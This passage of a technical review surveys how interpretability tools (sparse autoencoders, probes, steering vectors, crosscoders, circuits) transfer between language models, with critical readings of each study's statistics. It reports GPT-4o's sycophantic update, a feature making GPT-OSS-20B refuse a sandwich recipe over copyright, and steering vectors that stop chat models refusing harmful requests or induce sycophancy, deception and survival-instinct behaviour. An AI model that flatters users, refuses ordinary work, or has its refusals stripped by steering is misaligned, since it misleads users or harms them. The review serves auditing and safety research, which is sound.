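It also assumes that the small model's SAE already exists. By the paper's estimates, training that SAE takes about two thirds as much computation as training the large one from scratch, so someone who wanted only the large model's SAE would use more computation by training the small one first. The head start seems to shrink with more training, since the fitted curves of error against computation fall more slowly for the converted SAEs on both Pythia and GPT-2. The converted SAEs also inherited features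 that never fire. Adapting a base model's SAE to its chat version, as in the Mistral experiment, takes much less computation.

### Moved probes and language vectors

Chen and colleagues trained linear probes on Pythia-70M's activations for eight classification datasets. They then used a linear map to bring Pythia-160M's activations into Pythia-70M's smaller activation space and applied the probes there. On average, these probes were about as accurate as probes trained directly on Pythia-160M, although they used no labeled activations from that model.

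They also tested probes that read only the strengths of 1 to 50 SAE features. When moved without refitting, these probes did better than probes on random features but worse than probes on the larger model's own SAE, and they did especially badly on datasets about programming code and languages. Refitting them on Pythia-160M closed most of the gap, which shows that the moved features carried the information. But refitting requires labels from the new model, which the map was supposed to make unnecessary. Both models are very small, so the experiment is weak evidence about frontier models.

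For steering, the researchers tried to make the two Gemma-2 models answer in another language without asking for it in the prompts. For each of 20 European languages, they computed a vector as the difference between average activations on text in that language and on English text. After moving a vector to the other model, they rescaled it to length 1 and set its strength from that model's own activations. The table gives the share of 163 responses in the target language, for a selection of languages.

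| Language | 2B model, own vector | 9B model, own vector | 9B model, vector from 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 81% | 85% | 83% |
| Spanish | 74% | 80% | 69% |
| Swedish | 69% | 79% | 31% |
| Danish | 42% | 65% | 14% |
| Greek | 85% | 87% | 4% |
| Czech | 42% | 55% | 0% |
| French | 83% | 9% | 69% |
| Portuguese | 76% | 9% | 62% |

The moved vectors produced the target language in more than half of the responses for six languages, and in at most 4% for twelve. They worked better for languages that are common in the web text used to fit the maps. That text contains little Greek or Czech, so a map fitted to it may not capture how the second model represents them. The two models may also represent common languages more similarly, which would give the same pattern.

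The 9B model's own vectors hardly worked for French, Italian, Dutch or Portuguese, although the corresponding 2B vectors worked well on the 2B model and after the move. Something other than the map probably went wrong. These four languages make the moved vectors look better than they should. Across all 20 languages, the moved vectors averaged 22% and the 9B model's own averaged 32%, but without those four the averages were 13% and 37%.

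Vectors for following formatting instructions transferred less well, sometimes matching the target model's own vectors but never beating them. Chen and colleagues suspect this is because they fitted the maps on text without the markers that surround a user's message in a chat model. They had computed the vectors at the end of the prompt, right after such markers. If they are right, fitting the map on conversations should help when moving a tool for a chat model.

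### Steering larger models with vectors from smaller ones

Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, fitted a map on unembedding vectors instead of activations. A model compares these vectors with its final activation to score each possible next token. Models with the same tokenizer have one such vector per token, so their vectors can be paired by token, and a least-squares fit on 100,000 tokens gives a map without running any text through either model.

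One study used a linear map to move steering vectors from Llama 3 1B and 3B to the 8B model. The vectors covered seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal, survival instinct and coordination with other AIs. The study tested them on two-choice questions in which one answer shows the behaviour, and measured the probability that the model chose that answer. In most cases, that probability changed with steering strength in much the same way for moved vectors as for the 8B model's own. In a second test on GPT-2, moved vectors reduced toxic text about as well as native ones in most pairs of models.

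Lee and colleagues attribute the success to the way each layer adds to the residual stream. A vector added at an earlier layer partly survives to the last one, where it raises the scores of tokens that point in a similar direction. For example, after moving from the 8B model to the 3B one, the vector for preferring quick rewards lay near words such as "simpler" and "immediate". This suggests that the method suits behaviours that show up in particular words. It may work less well in families where the arrangement of token vectors differs between models. Lee and colleagues compared the pairwise angles among 20,000 tokens and found strong agreement within GPT-2 but low agreement within Gemma-2.

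Maps fitted on activations have nonetheless moved steering vectors between Gemma-2 models. In *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, Bello, Das and colleagues (2025) computed a direction that separates harmless from harmful requests and used it to stop the chat models from refusing harmful ones. Vectors moved from the 2B to the 9B model, and from the 9B to the 2B, had about the same effect as the receiving model's own vector. The test used 15 responses at each steering strength, too few to detect a moderate difference.

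Bello and colleagues also convert the steering vector δ to Aδ + p, where A is the map's matrix and p its offset. By the derivation above, the offset should cancel. Including it turns even a zero steering vector into p in the new model. The converted vectors still worked, so the offset may have been small compared with the mapped vectors, but this conversion could fail on a pair of models where the offset is large.

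Their broader test covered a set of two-choice tasks. At each steering strength, they correlated the 9B model's preferences under its own vector with its preferences under the moved vector, and found high correlations for most tasks. These correlations overstate the agreement because both sets of preferences come from the same model on the same questions. Where the model already leans strongly one way, the two sets will agree even if neither vector has much effect. Correlating the changes each vector makes to the unsteered model's preferences would be a fairer test.

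Bello and colleagues' third piece of evidence is weaker still. They tried to reproduce the 16,384 decoder vectors of an SAE for Gemma-2 2B by applying a linear map to those of an SAE for the 9B model, pairing the vectors by their position in the list. The error, measured as the square root of the summed squares, was about 114. If every decoder vector has length 1, as is usual, the same measure for the 2B vectors themselves is √16,384 = 128, so the map left (114/128)² = 79% of their squared length unexplained. The 9B vectors have 3,584 dimensions, so a least-squares fit between unrelated vectors would leave about 1 − 3,584/16,384 = 78%. The two lists therefore look unrelated, as expected, since nothing makes separately trained SAEs list their features in the same order. Bello and colleagues report that random matrices did much worse, perhaps because the vectors in those matrices were longer.

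Bello and colleagues note that Oozeer and colleagues (2025), who moved steering vectors mainly with a nonlinear network, reported mixed or negative results for linear maps.

Lee and colleagues provide only indirect evidence that a vector from a base model can be reused unchanged on its chat version. The angles among token vectors were almost the same in Llama 3 base models and their instruction-tuned versions, with correlations near 1. But chat training can change how the middle layers use a direction without moving the token vectors, and in Gemma-2-2B it changed which features were most specific to harmful requests.

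### Probes and steering vectors across three families

Sadeghi and Becker compared probes and steering vectors on the same three models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. The models come from different developers and have different tokenizers, so their tokens do not line up. The researchers therefore used only the activation at the last token of each text, which falls on the same word in every model. For each pair of models, they fitted a separate map in each direction, using 12,800 sentences and half-sentences from Wikipedia.

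They first looked for the best direction for each job within a single model. The simplest candidate is the difference Δμ between the average activations of the two classes. An alternative corrects it for the way activations spread within each class:

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ

Here Σ is the covariance within the classes, I is the identity matrix, and a small λ gives a strong correction. As λ grows, w approaches the direction of Δμ. The researchers compared steering vectors at a fixed side effect, meaning each changed the model's next-token predictions on unrelated sentences by the same amount. Otherwise a vector could score better just by disturbing the model more.

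In all three models, the best probe for both truthfulness and sentiment needed a stronger correction than the best steering vector. The same was true of 59 of the 60 combinations of layer, model and concept in a wider search. On Gemma, Δμ barely detected truthfulness (an AUC of 0.60) but still steered it. Probes and steering vectors can thus differ even within a single model, and a probe that detects a concept well may steer it poorly.

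The researchers moved the corrected direction between models as the probe and Δμ as the steering vector. The probe's score is the moved probe's above-chance AUC divided by that of the target model's own probe. The steering score is the moved vector's effect divided by that of the target model's own vector.

| Move | Truthfulness: probe | Truthfulness: steering | Sentiment: probe | Sentiment: steering |
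|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama to Qwen | 81% | 64% | 89% | 93% |
| Llama to Gemma | 89% | 44% | 86% | 72% |
| Qwen to Llama | 83% | 54% | 91% | 65% |
| Qwen to Gemma | 88% | 53% | 91% | 70% |
| Gemma to Llama | 91% | 62% | 91% | 70% |
| Gemma to Qwen | 89% | 69% | 91% | 81% |

Moved probes kept 81 to 91%. Steering vectors kept less than the corresponding probe in 11 of 12 cases, with the exception of sentiment moved from Llama to Qwen.

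The evidence for a general difference is weaker than that count suggests. Before the experiment, Sadeghi and Becker set the threshold for strong sharing at 80% and counted anything below 50% as weak. By these rules, the probe transferred and the steering vector did not in only one case, truthfulness from Llama to Gemma. Both transferred in two sentiment cases, and the other nine cases were inconclusive, mostly because steering fell between the two thresholds. The 12 cases also come from only three models, so an oddity in any one model would affect eight cases.

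The AUC scale also makes the moved probes look better, because the native probes scored 0.96 to 0.98, close to the maximum. Measured in standard deviations of separation, the moved probes kept 65 to 79% of the native separation and beat steering in 9 cases instead of the 11 found with AUC. This loss matters a good deal for an auditor with a strict limit on false alarms. If the scores form bell curves of equal width, a native probe with an AUC of 0.96 catches about 56% of positives while flagging 1% of negatives. A moved probe that keeps 85% of the above-chance AUC has an AUC of 0.89 and catches about 28% at the same false alarm rate.

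Some of the loss may come from the maps. They explained 48 to 70% of the variance in activations on new Wikipedia sentences but only 13 to 47% on the texts about truthfulness and sentiment. There was a similar mismatch for Chen and colleagues' formatting vectors. Fitting the maps on unlabelled text closer to the target concept might help both probes and steering vectors. The researchers also chose the strength of the correction using labels from the target model, which an auditor would not have. The best value was similar in all three models, so this probably gave the probes little advantage.

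The experiment also tested the two conversion laws by swapping them. When the researchers converted probes with the steering law, all four moves into Gemma failed, keeping between −10% and 17% of the above-chance AUC. When they converted Δμ with the probe law, the vectors from Gemma had almost no effect on the other models, while the steering law gave 62 to 81%. The choice of law matters most for Gemma because its Δμ has large components unrelated to the concept.

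Rotations, which preserve all angles, moved probes about as well as the ordinary maps in 10 of the 12 cases. The exceptions were the two sentiment probes moved into Gemma, which kept 57% and 76% with rotations, compared with 86% and 91% with the ordinary maps. Success varies with the pair of models, but three models are too few to tell which design choices cause the variation.

The angle between a moved vector and the target model's own vector is a poor guide to whether the moved vector works. The sentiment vectors moved into Gemma had cosines of −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's own Δμ, yet they had 72% and 70% of its steering effect. Similarly, in the fine-tuning experiments, the rotation of a direction did not predict which probes lost accuracy.

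The gap between moved probes and moved steering vectors was clearer for a third concept, "unknown". Sadeghi and Becker built directions that separate questions a model can answer from those it cannot, and used them to make models admit ignorance. Moved probes kept 89 to 96% of the above-chance AUC. Moved steering vectors produced only 30 to 79% of the extra admissions that the target's own vector produced on questions where the model had guessed wrongly and inconsistently. Probes still transferred better in all six cases when the researchers measured separation in standard deviations instead of AUC.

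### A lie probe that needs no map

A probe can also take as input an activation's similarities to the activations of a shared set of anchor inputs, the approach of Moschella and colleagues and of Bakker and Louizos. This requires no map between models, but it assumes that angles between activations are roughly the same in both. Rotation preserves these angles, but stretching can change them. In the two-coordinate example above, the forward map shrinks the 45-degree angle between (1, 1) and (1, 0) to about 9 degrees.

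Nyoma (2026) reports in *Rift*, a single-author preprint, that a deception probe of this kind, fitted on one model family, detected lies in two other families with a mean AUC of 0.933. The AUC fell to 0.821 when the method of getting the model to lie also changed.

The second figure is the better guide, because the prompts alone reveal much about which answers are lies. In a related test on Qwen2.5-1.5B, Nyoma asked for lies through a fiction game and for honest answers through short direct questions. A probe fitted on 12 geography facts perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history, but the preprint acknowledges that it could have done so by recognising the fiction game. The drop from 0.933 to 0.821 is a loss of about 40% of the separation, measured in standard deviations, so a good part of the cross-family result seems to depend on a shared prompt format. The identical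 replies in the Apollo probe's training data partly guard against this problem.

Nyoma also tried to steer with the deception direction. Adding it to an honest run produced incoherent text instead of a lie in all eight trials, and subtracting it from a deceptive run never produced the truth in another eight. Nyoma concludes that the direction can be used to detect deception but not to control it. Eight trials of each kind are too few to establish that, because a method that worked 30% of the time would still fail all eight about 6% of the time. The incoherent text may also mean that the steering was too strong. Sadeghi and Becker's results suggest trying other directions too, since the one that detects a concept best is rarely the one that changes it most.

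## One dictionary for two models of different architecture

A linear map can move a probe for deception or a vector for Spanish from one model to another, but it doesn't help find behaviour that nobody has thought to look for. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o overly sycophantic. Model diffing compares the internals of two models to find such differences. Anthropic has used it to track how Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed during training.

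One tool for this is the crosscoder, an SAE trained on two or more models at once that gives every feature a vector in each model. Jack Lindsey and others at Anthropic introduced it in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (2024). The published applications that followed all compared a base model with its fine-tuned version, until *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) applied a crosscoder to models from different developers, which share neither coordinates nor a tokenizer.

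### Shared and exclusive features

Let x be the first model's activation at some point in a text and y the second model's activation at the same point. Leaving out offsets, a crosscoder computes

f = BatchTopK(½(E_A x + E_B y))

x̂ = D_A f

ŷ = D_B f

Each model has its own encoder E and decoder D, so the models' widths can differ. BatchTopK works like TopK but keeps the strongest features across a whole batch of tokens, so some tokens get more active features than others. Training minimises the sum of the two reconstruction errors, ‖x − x̂‖² + ‖y − ŷ‖².

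A feature therefore has one strength per token but two decoder columns, dᴬ and dᴮ. The relative decoder norm compares their lengths:

R = ‖dᴬ‖ / (‖dᴬ‖ + ‖dᴮ‖)

A value near 0.5 means the feature matters about equally in both reconstructions. A value near 1 marks it as exclusive to model A, and a value near 0 as exclusive to model B.

Training favours shared features because the dictionary has limited room. Suppose that representing a concept removes one unit of error from each model that has it. A shared feature then removes two units and an exclusive feature removes one, but each takes up one dictionary entry and counts equally towards the limit on how many features can be active at once. An exclusive concept therefore has to be twice as common, or twice as important, to reduce error by the same amount. Siddharth Mishra-Sharma and others at Anthropic described this bias in *Insights on Crosscoder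 Model Diffing* (2025).

Older crosscoders could also make the opposite mistake and represent a shared concept as exclusive to one model. Instead of BatchTopK, they added a penalty to the loss for each active feature, proportional to its strength times the sum of its two column lengths. Suppose a feature fires at strength 1, the penalty rate is 1, and the concept has length 1 in model A and 0.4 in model B. The best column length s for model A minimises (1 − s)² + s, which gives s = 0.5. For model B, (0.4 − s)² + s is smallest at s = 0, because the penalty outweighs the gain in accuracy. R is then 1, although a faithful value would be 1/1.4 ≈ 0.71. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Julian Minder and others, 2025) describes such errors. BatchTopK does not penalise column length, so it avoids this error, but the bias towards shared features remains.

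### Reserving features for one model

Jiralerspong and Bricken dealt with that bias by dividing the dictionary in advance. In their Dedicated Feature Crosscoder, one set of features belongs to model A, another to model B, and the rest are shared. Writing f_A, f_B and f_S for the strengths in the three sets, the loss is

L = ‖x − D_A(f_A, f_S)‖² + ‖y − D_B(f_B, f_S)‖² + αL_aux

The last term revives features that have stopped firing. Model B's error does not affect the features in A's set, and their columns for model B are exactly zero. An ordinary crosscoder only approximates this separation. In an ordinary crosscoder trained on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, the 500 features that leaned most towards Llama had an average R of 0.89, and the 500 that leaned most towards Qwen averaged 0.17. Both kinds of crosscoder left 0.183 of the variance unexplained, so reserving features did not hurt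 reconstruction.

To test whether the reserved features find real differences, the researchers built artificial activations from 2,048 known concepts, each a random direction in a 256-dimensional space. Each simulated model had 51 concepts that the other lacked. The researchers applied a random linear transformation and a shift to model B's concepts to imitate the unrelated coordinates of two real models. A concept counted as found if some feature's decoder column had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

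The dedicated version found more exclusive concepts than an ordinary crosscoder, especially when the dictionary had fewer entries than there were concepts, which is probably the case for real models. Both learned exclusive concepts later in training than shared ones, which supports the explanation of the bias, but the delay was shorter in the dedicated version. It also usually had more false positives, which are features in an exclusive set that represented a shared concept or no concept.

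It also beat a third design, from Mishra-Sharma's group, but that comparison is less informative. The third design reserves some features as shared and requires their decoder columns to be identical in the two models. This makes sense for a base model and its fine-tuned version, which have the same coordinates. In the simulation, the random transformation had scrambled the coordinates, so no single vector could represent a shared concept in both models.

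The simulation is also easier than the real case because one exact linear transformation relates its shared concepts. The linear maps that Sadeghi and Becker fitted between real models left 30 to 52% of the variance unexplained, even on Wikipedia text. Two real models may represent the same concept in ways that no linear transformation connects, and a crosscoder would then probably list it as two concepts, each exclusive to one model.

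### What the crosscoders found

Jiralerspong and Bricken used crosscoders to compare two pairs of models. The first pair was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. The second was GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, which DeepSeek made by distilling its R1 reasoning model into Qwen3-8B. Each crosscoder had 131,072 features, with 5% reserved for each model, and was trained on 100 million pairs of activations from the middle layers. Half of the text came from web pages and half from chats.

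The models in a pair split text into different tokens, so the researchers first had to match up the tokens. If one model reads "1989" as a single token and the other as "198" and "9", the procedure widens the shorter stretch until both stretches cover the same text, then pairs the activations at the last token of each. In a test on 1,000 texts per pair, it succeeded on at least 99%. Most failures were chats with unusual characters such as emoji.

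The reserved features are only candidates. The two exclusive sets hold 13,108 of them, and a person would need about 1,090 hours to check each for five minutes. The researchers had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 label each feature and flag those that might relate to harm, such as censorship, deception or bias. They then added the flagged features' vectors to the activations of the model under study, or subtracted them, to see whether its answers changed. The table shows the clearest results.

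| Feature | Model | Effect of adding it | Effect of subtracting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment with Chinese Communist Party positions | Qwen3-8B | Propaganda-like answers | More truthful answers about Tiananmen Square, which the model otherwise refuses to discuss |
| American exceptionalism | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Strong claims of American superiority | No interpretable change |
| Copyright refusal | GPT-OSS-20B | Refuses to give a sandwich recipe, citing copyright | Attempts the requested text, but mostly invents it |
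| Alignment with Chinese Communist Party positions | DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | Propaganda-like answers | Less censorship |

Claude rated the models' answers to 30 prompts at each steering strength for the two ideological features in the first pair. Steering with either feature strongly changed the ratings of the model it belonged to and barely changed the other model's. When prompts were about other countries, the steered models still brought up China or America, so the features do not represent propaganda or national pride in general. The crosscoder also found narrower Qwen features for Taiwan's sovereignty, Hong Kong's status and the "debt trap" criticism of Chinese lending. An ordinary crosscoder trained on the same pair found only one broad feature for party positions.

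The copyright feature is the best evidence that the method can find something unexpected, because Jiralerspong and Bricken had not known that GPT-OSS-20B differed from the other model in this way. Earlier work had led them to look for the ideological features. The party-alignment feature in the DeepSeek model is weaker evidence than it appears. That model started from Qwen's weights, so the feature does not independently confirm the result for Qwen3-8B.

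The researchers trained five crosscoders on the Llama and Qwen pair, varying the share of reserved features and the random seed. The broad Chinese feature appeared in all five, the American exceptionalism feature in four, and the narrower Chinese features in two or three. As with ordinary SAEs, one run that fails to find a feature is poor evidence that the model lacks it.

### How exclusive the features are

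Real models come without a list of true differences, so Jiralerspong and Bricken tested exclusivity separately. They transferred a feature's vector to the other model by model stitching, using a linear map fitted separately from the crosscoder. They then steered each model with its own version of the vector on three open prompts such as "Tell me something". Claude rated the similarity of the two effects from 1 to 5, and the exclusivity score was 6 minus that rating. The reserved features mostly scored close to 5. The most lopsided features of the ordinary crosscoder had a second cluster of scores around 1, which means that the effects of the features in that cluster transferred well. All the ideological and copyright features in the table scored 5.

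A score of 5 can also mean that the map failed. One of the printed examples with this maximum score is a Llama feature for floating islands. Adding it made Llama talk about floating resorts and bridges, but the moved version made Qwen repeat phrases about "the user", even though Qwen very likely has a representation of islands. In the Gemma-2 experiments of Chen and colleagues, the Czech vector moved from the 2B to the 9B model produced no Czech, although the 9B model wrote Czech with its own vector. The exclusivity score would make Czech look like a feature of the 2B model alone.

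The conversion may add to the problem. According to the paper's formula, the moved vector includes the map's offset, which should cancel for a steering vector. Bello and colleagues also included it. A large offset would push every moved vector in the same direction. In three of the five printed examples, Qwen ended up repeating "the user" whatever the feature, which fits this explanation, but Qwen may also break down like this under strong steering. Either fault would affect both kinds of crosscoder, so it casts more doubt on individual scores than on the comparison between the two kinds.

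The finding that steering had no effect on the other model has a similar weakness. A feature reserved for Qwen has no vector in Llama, so any test on Llama needs a vector converted by some other means, and a poorly converted vector would also have no effect. Jiralerspong and Bricken claim only that Qwen has a direction for party alignment with no linear counterpart in Llama, so Llama may still encode just as much information about the party's positions.

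### More finds, more false alarms

Jiralerspong and Bricken accept the extra false positives because missing a real difference can be worse for an auditor than checking a false one. They say most of the features their method marks as exclusive to one model do not reflect a meaningful difference in behaviour, and they recommend the method as a first screen. This is reasonable if the later checks are dependable. Steering a model with its own feature is a fairly direct test of what the feature does, but it cannot show that another model lacks the feature.

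The screen can also discard real differences. Claude flags features based on their labels, and a harmful tendency may have a harmless-sounding label. Some features with clear labels, such as one for Falun Gong in Qwen, had no consistent effect when the researchers steered with them.

The number of exclusive features does not measure how different two models are. The researchers reserved 6,554 dictionary entries for each model before training, and training fills most of them whether or not the models differ that much. Smaller reserved sets of 1% and 3% still captured the main ideological features but missed some of the narrower ones.

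A trained crosscoder cannot be used on a third model, because it has no encoder or decoder for that model. Its labels do not carry over either, because "exclusive" describes a feature only relative to the other model in the pair. Qwen's feature for party alignment is exclusive when Qwen is compared with Llama, but it might well be shared with the DeepSeek model derived from Qwen. Comparing every pair of ten models takes 45 crosscoders, although an auditor who compares each release only with its predecessor needs one per release.

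Each crosscoder took modest resources to build for models of this size. Collecting the activations for a pair of models took about a day on three high-end graphics processors, and training took another day on one. Labelling the features took about 500,000 queries to Claude. Almost the same settings worked for both pairs, so researchers can rebuild the crosscoder with the same recipe. But in preliminary experiments, the dedicated crosscoder performed poorly at comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version, a comparison that auditors often need.

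### Persona vectors moved through the shared features

A crosscoder can also move a steering vector from one model to another without a linear map. Jiralerspong and Bricken tried this with persona vectors, the directions for character traits described in *Persona Vectors* (Runjin Chen and others, 2025). They computed vectors in Llama for sycophancy, evil and hallucination. For each vector, they picked the ten shared features whose Llama columns had the highest cosine similarity to it. They then averaged those features' Qwen columns, weighted by cosine similarity, and scaled the result to the original vector's length.

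The transferred sycophancy vector made Qwen flatter the user and agree with everything, much as the original did in Llama. The evil vector made Llama's replies dark and nihilistic, and Qwen's manipulative and predatory. With the hallucination vector, both models invented Nobel Prize winners. The evidence is a set of example replies. There is no count of how often each vector worked and no comparison with a vector extracted from Qwen itself.

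None of the three vectors was close to any single feature. The highest cosines were 0.38 for sycophancy, 0.35 for evil and 0.26 for hallucination. The ten features for the evil vector included ones for torture, manipulation and fraud. Adding the average of ten such vectors would probably make Qwen sound evil even if the original vector had been transferred rather inaccurately. The researchers wanted to check whether shared features mean similar things in the two models, and the experiment is therefore better evidence for that than for the accuracy of this way of transferring vectors.

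### Features in Mamba and in transformers

All four models in these comparisons are transformers. Mamba is a harder test because it has no attention heads. Three studies of how far its features match a transformer's report very different figures. All three used separate SAEs and compared them afterwards.

Wang and colleagues (2024) found that Pythia features matched Mamba features (0.74) almost as well as they matched those of a second Pythia model (0.76). Even two sets of SAEs trained on the same Pythia model matched with an average of only 0.81. The Mamba figure is 0.26 short of a perfect match. Of that gap, 0.19 appears when only the SAE training changes, another 0.05 when the model's seed also changes, and 0.02 when the architecture changes.

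That last figure may be too small. Mamba has 24 layers with an SAE on each, and Pythia has 12, so every Pythia feature had twice as many candidates to match in Mamba as in the second Pythia model, which raises the best correlation. Correlations near 1 mostly came from features that fire on a single token, such as a punctuation mark or a suffix. More complex features usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8, even when the matched features shared a theme. The two models also used the same tokenizer and training data, which should make token-level features especially easy to match.

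Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026) reported in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers via Sparse Autoencoders* that 99.98% of Mamba-130M's features aligned with a feature in Pythia-70M. They recorded which of 10 million Wikipedia tokens each feature fired on, ignoring how strongly it fired, and compared features by Jaccard similarity, the number of tokens on which both features fire divided by the number on which at least one does. They matched each Mamba feature to the most similar Pythia feature and called it aligned if the similarity was above 0.35.

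The best matches had Jaccard similarities of only 0.234 to 0.412, and the researchers chose the cut-off after seeing that range. Even the best-matched pair fired together on only 41% of the tokens where either feature fired. If two features fire equally often and overlap on a share o of their tokens, their Jaccard similarity is o/(2 − o), so a similarity of 0.35 means an overlap of 52%, and 0.412 means 58%.

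The narrow range of scores is also odd, with 12,285 of 12,288 features falling between 0.35 and 0.412. In the 2024 study, more than 30% of features had a correlation above 0.95 and others had hardly any match. One possible explanation is that the Mamba SAE's features fire very often. If a Mamba feature fires on 38% of tokens and some Pythia feature fires on nearly every token, their similarity is about 0.38, whatever either feature represents. SAEs of this size usually have some features that never fire, which would score 0, but this one has none. Nagaraj and colleagues report no firing rates and acknowledge that they lack a baseline from random pairs, which would settle the question.

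Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) report the opposite result in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, a paper mainly about improving Mamba by amplifying parts of its activations. In an appendix, they state that only 5% of features are transferable between Mamba and a transformer, GPT-2 Small, and give an activation similarity of 0.78 and a functional similarity of 0.23. They do not explain there what makes a feature transferable. GPT-2 Small learned from different text than Mamba did and splits text into tokens differently. Their SAE also compressed each activation from 768 numbers to 230, while the SAEs in the other studies expanded it into thousands of features. With so few features, each one probably mixes several concepts, which would make matches harder to find.

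| | Wang and colleagues | Nagaraj and colleagues | Mohan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer compared with Mamba-130M | Pythia-160M | Pythia-70M | GPT-2 Small |
| SAE features, transformer | 24,576 per layer | 32,768 | not stated separately |
| SAE features, Mamba | 24,576 per layer | 12,288 | 230 |
| Measure | correlation of strengths | overlap of tokens | undefined |
| Baseline | second model seed, second SAE seed | none | none |
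| Result | average of 0.74 | 99.98% aligned | 5% transferable |

Most of the contrast between the studies could come from their different measures. For example, two features might each fire on one token in 1,000 and share 60% of those tokens. Their Jaccard similarity would be 0.6/1.4 = 0.43, higher than any pair in the study by Nagaraj and colleagues, so they would count as aligned. If both always fire at the same strength, their correlation would be about 0.6, below the average that Wang and colleagues found. If they also push their models towards different next words, they would count as different in a test of function. The gap between 0.78 and 0.23 in the study by Mohan and colleagues would fit features that respond to similar text but have different effects, though without definitions of the two measures this is only a guess.

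Model size explains little of the disagreement, because the models in all three studies have between 70 and 160 million parameters. The figures may not apply to larger models, which probably have more of the complex features that matched less well in the 2024 study. That study also found lower correlations for complex features between two Pythia models, so a lower average in larger models would not by itself point to a difference in architecture. A fair test would also need to compare models of the same architecture trained from different seeds.

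The right measure for an auditor depends on the tool. If features in the two models fire on the same text, that is encouraging evidence that a detector can be rebuilt on Mamba from the same labelled data. It is much weaker evidence that a transformer's steering vector would work on Mamba, and neither Wang and colleagues nor Nagaraj and colleagues tested a vector moved from one architecture to the other.

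## Circuits checked across training and model size

A probe or an SAE feature is a vector, so researchers can try it on another model unchanged or convert it with a map. A circuit is made up of particular components of one model, and another model may have nothing that corresponds to them. The part of a circuit analysis most likely to carry over is the explanation of how the model does a task.

### How researchers find a circuit

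Most methods start from two prompts that differ in one detail and have different correct answers. In the task with John and Mary, the model should complete "John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and "Mary gave a drink to" with "John". Researchers measure the logit difference, which is the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John" before the model converts scores into probabilities.

In activation patching, researchers run the model on two prompts, then rerun the second with one component's output copied from the first. If the logit difference is 3 on the first prompt and −3 on the second, and the copied output raises the second to −1.5, the component has recovered 1.5 of a possible 6, or 25%. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) patched each attention head of GPT-2 small in this way at the last token. The three heads with the highest recovery were those that earlier researchers had identified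 as name movers, which attend to the correct name and copy it. The search took about seven minutes on an ordinary processor.

Patching requires a separate run for every component, which is slow for larger models or hundreds of checkpoints. Attribution methods estimate every component's effect at once. They take the difference in each component's output between the two prompts and multiply it by the gradient, the rate at which the logit difference changes with that output. The estimate is reliable only for small changes, so a widely used version, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), averages the gradient over several points on the straight line between the two inputs.

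These scores only rank the connections, so researchers still have to decide how many to include in the circuit. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Curt Tigges and his colleagues chose the smallest set of connections that kept at least 80% of the model's performance when all the other connections carried misleading activations. In the example above, the circuit alone would need a logit difference of at least 2.4. A circuit can pass this test and still leave out components that contribute, and Tigges and his colleagues acknowledge that no definitive check for completeness exists.

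### The algorithm stays while the heads change

Tigges and his colleagues applied this procedure throughout the pretraining of Pythia, a family of open models trained on the same data, with 154 checkpoints saved for each model over 300 billion tokens. They searched for circuits in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, on four simple tasks: the name task, choosing "he" or "she" for a person named earlier, completing a span of years with a later year, and matching a verb to its subject.

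The name task has a known three-step solution, which the researchers also found in Pythia. The first group of heads detects that "John" has appeared twice. The second group uses this to steer the third away from "John". The third group includes name movers, which copy "Mary", and copy-suppression heads, which lower the score of the repeated name. Name movers appeared after 2 to 8 billion tokens in models of every size.

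The heads in these roles changed during training. In Pythia-160M, head 6 of layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and stopped being one at 30 billion. Near the end of training, head 9 of layer 5 stopped predicting the next item in a sequence, just as head 0 of layer 11 began to. The model's performance hardly changed, so other heads must have compensated.

To test whether the algorithm had survived, the researchers removed the heads responsible for each step and divided the resulting damage by the damage from removing every head that could act at that point. In models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the ratio was generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step. It did not shift suddenly when heads swapped roles. The test covers only the steps the researchers already knew, and they ran it only on the name task. At a ratio of 50%, other heads could also contribute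 substantially.

Pythia-160M has no duplicate-token heads, one of the two types of head that do the first step in the larger models. Copy-suppression heads help Pythia with the task but hurt GPT-2 small by lowering the score of the correct name.

Larger models also tended to have larger circuits. The correlation between model size and the number of components in the circuit was 0.9 for the task with years, 0.72 for names and verbs, and 0.6 for pronouns. These correlations come from at most six model sizes, and with six points a correlation must exceed about 0.81 to be significant at the 5% level. Larger models also have more components in total, so their circuits may be no larger as a share of the model.

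These findings do not give an auditor a circuit to reuse across models or checkpoints. Layer 4, head 6 in Pythia-2.8B does not correspond to layer 4, head 6 in Pythia-160M, and even in Pythia-160M the record of that head's role was out of date after 30 billion tokens. The researchers had to search again at every checkpoint. Their knowledge of the algorithm carried over, as did their tests for identifying name mover heads anywhere in a model. That saves the work of interpreting a circuit from scratch, at least for simple tasks in one family of models. According to the paper, harder tasks may allow several different algorithms.

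### The same circuit after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning starts from finished weights, so a list of heads is more likely to still apply afterward. Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, tested this on Llama-7B and three models fine-tuned from it. The prompts listed the contents of seven boxes, as in "The apple is in box F", and asked what one of them contained.

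The researchers found 72 attention heads in Llama-7B that do the task, divided into four groups. The first group collects information about each box, the next two find and pass on the right box's position in the list, and the last fetches the object from that position. The researchers then kept the same 72 heads in the fine-tuned models and replaced each remaining head's output with its average, leaving all the MLPs in place. Faithfulness here is the circuit's accuracy divided by the whole model's.

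| Model | Fine-tuned on | Accuracy, whole model | Accuracy, Llama-7B's circuit | Faithfulness |
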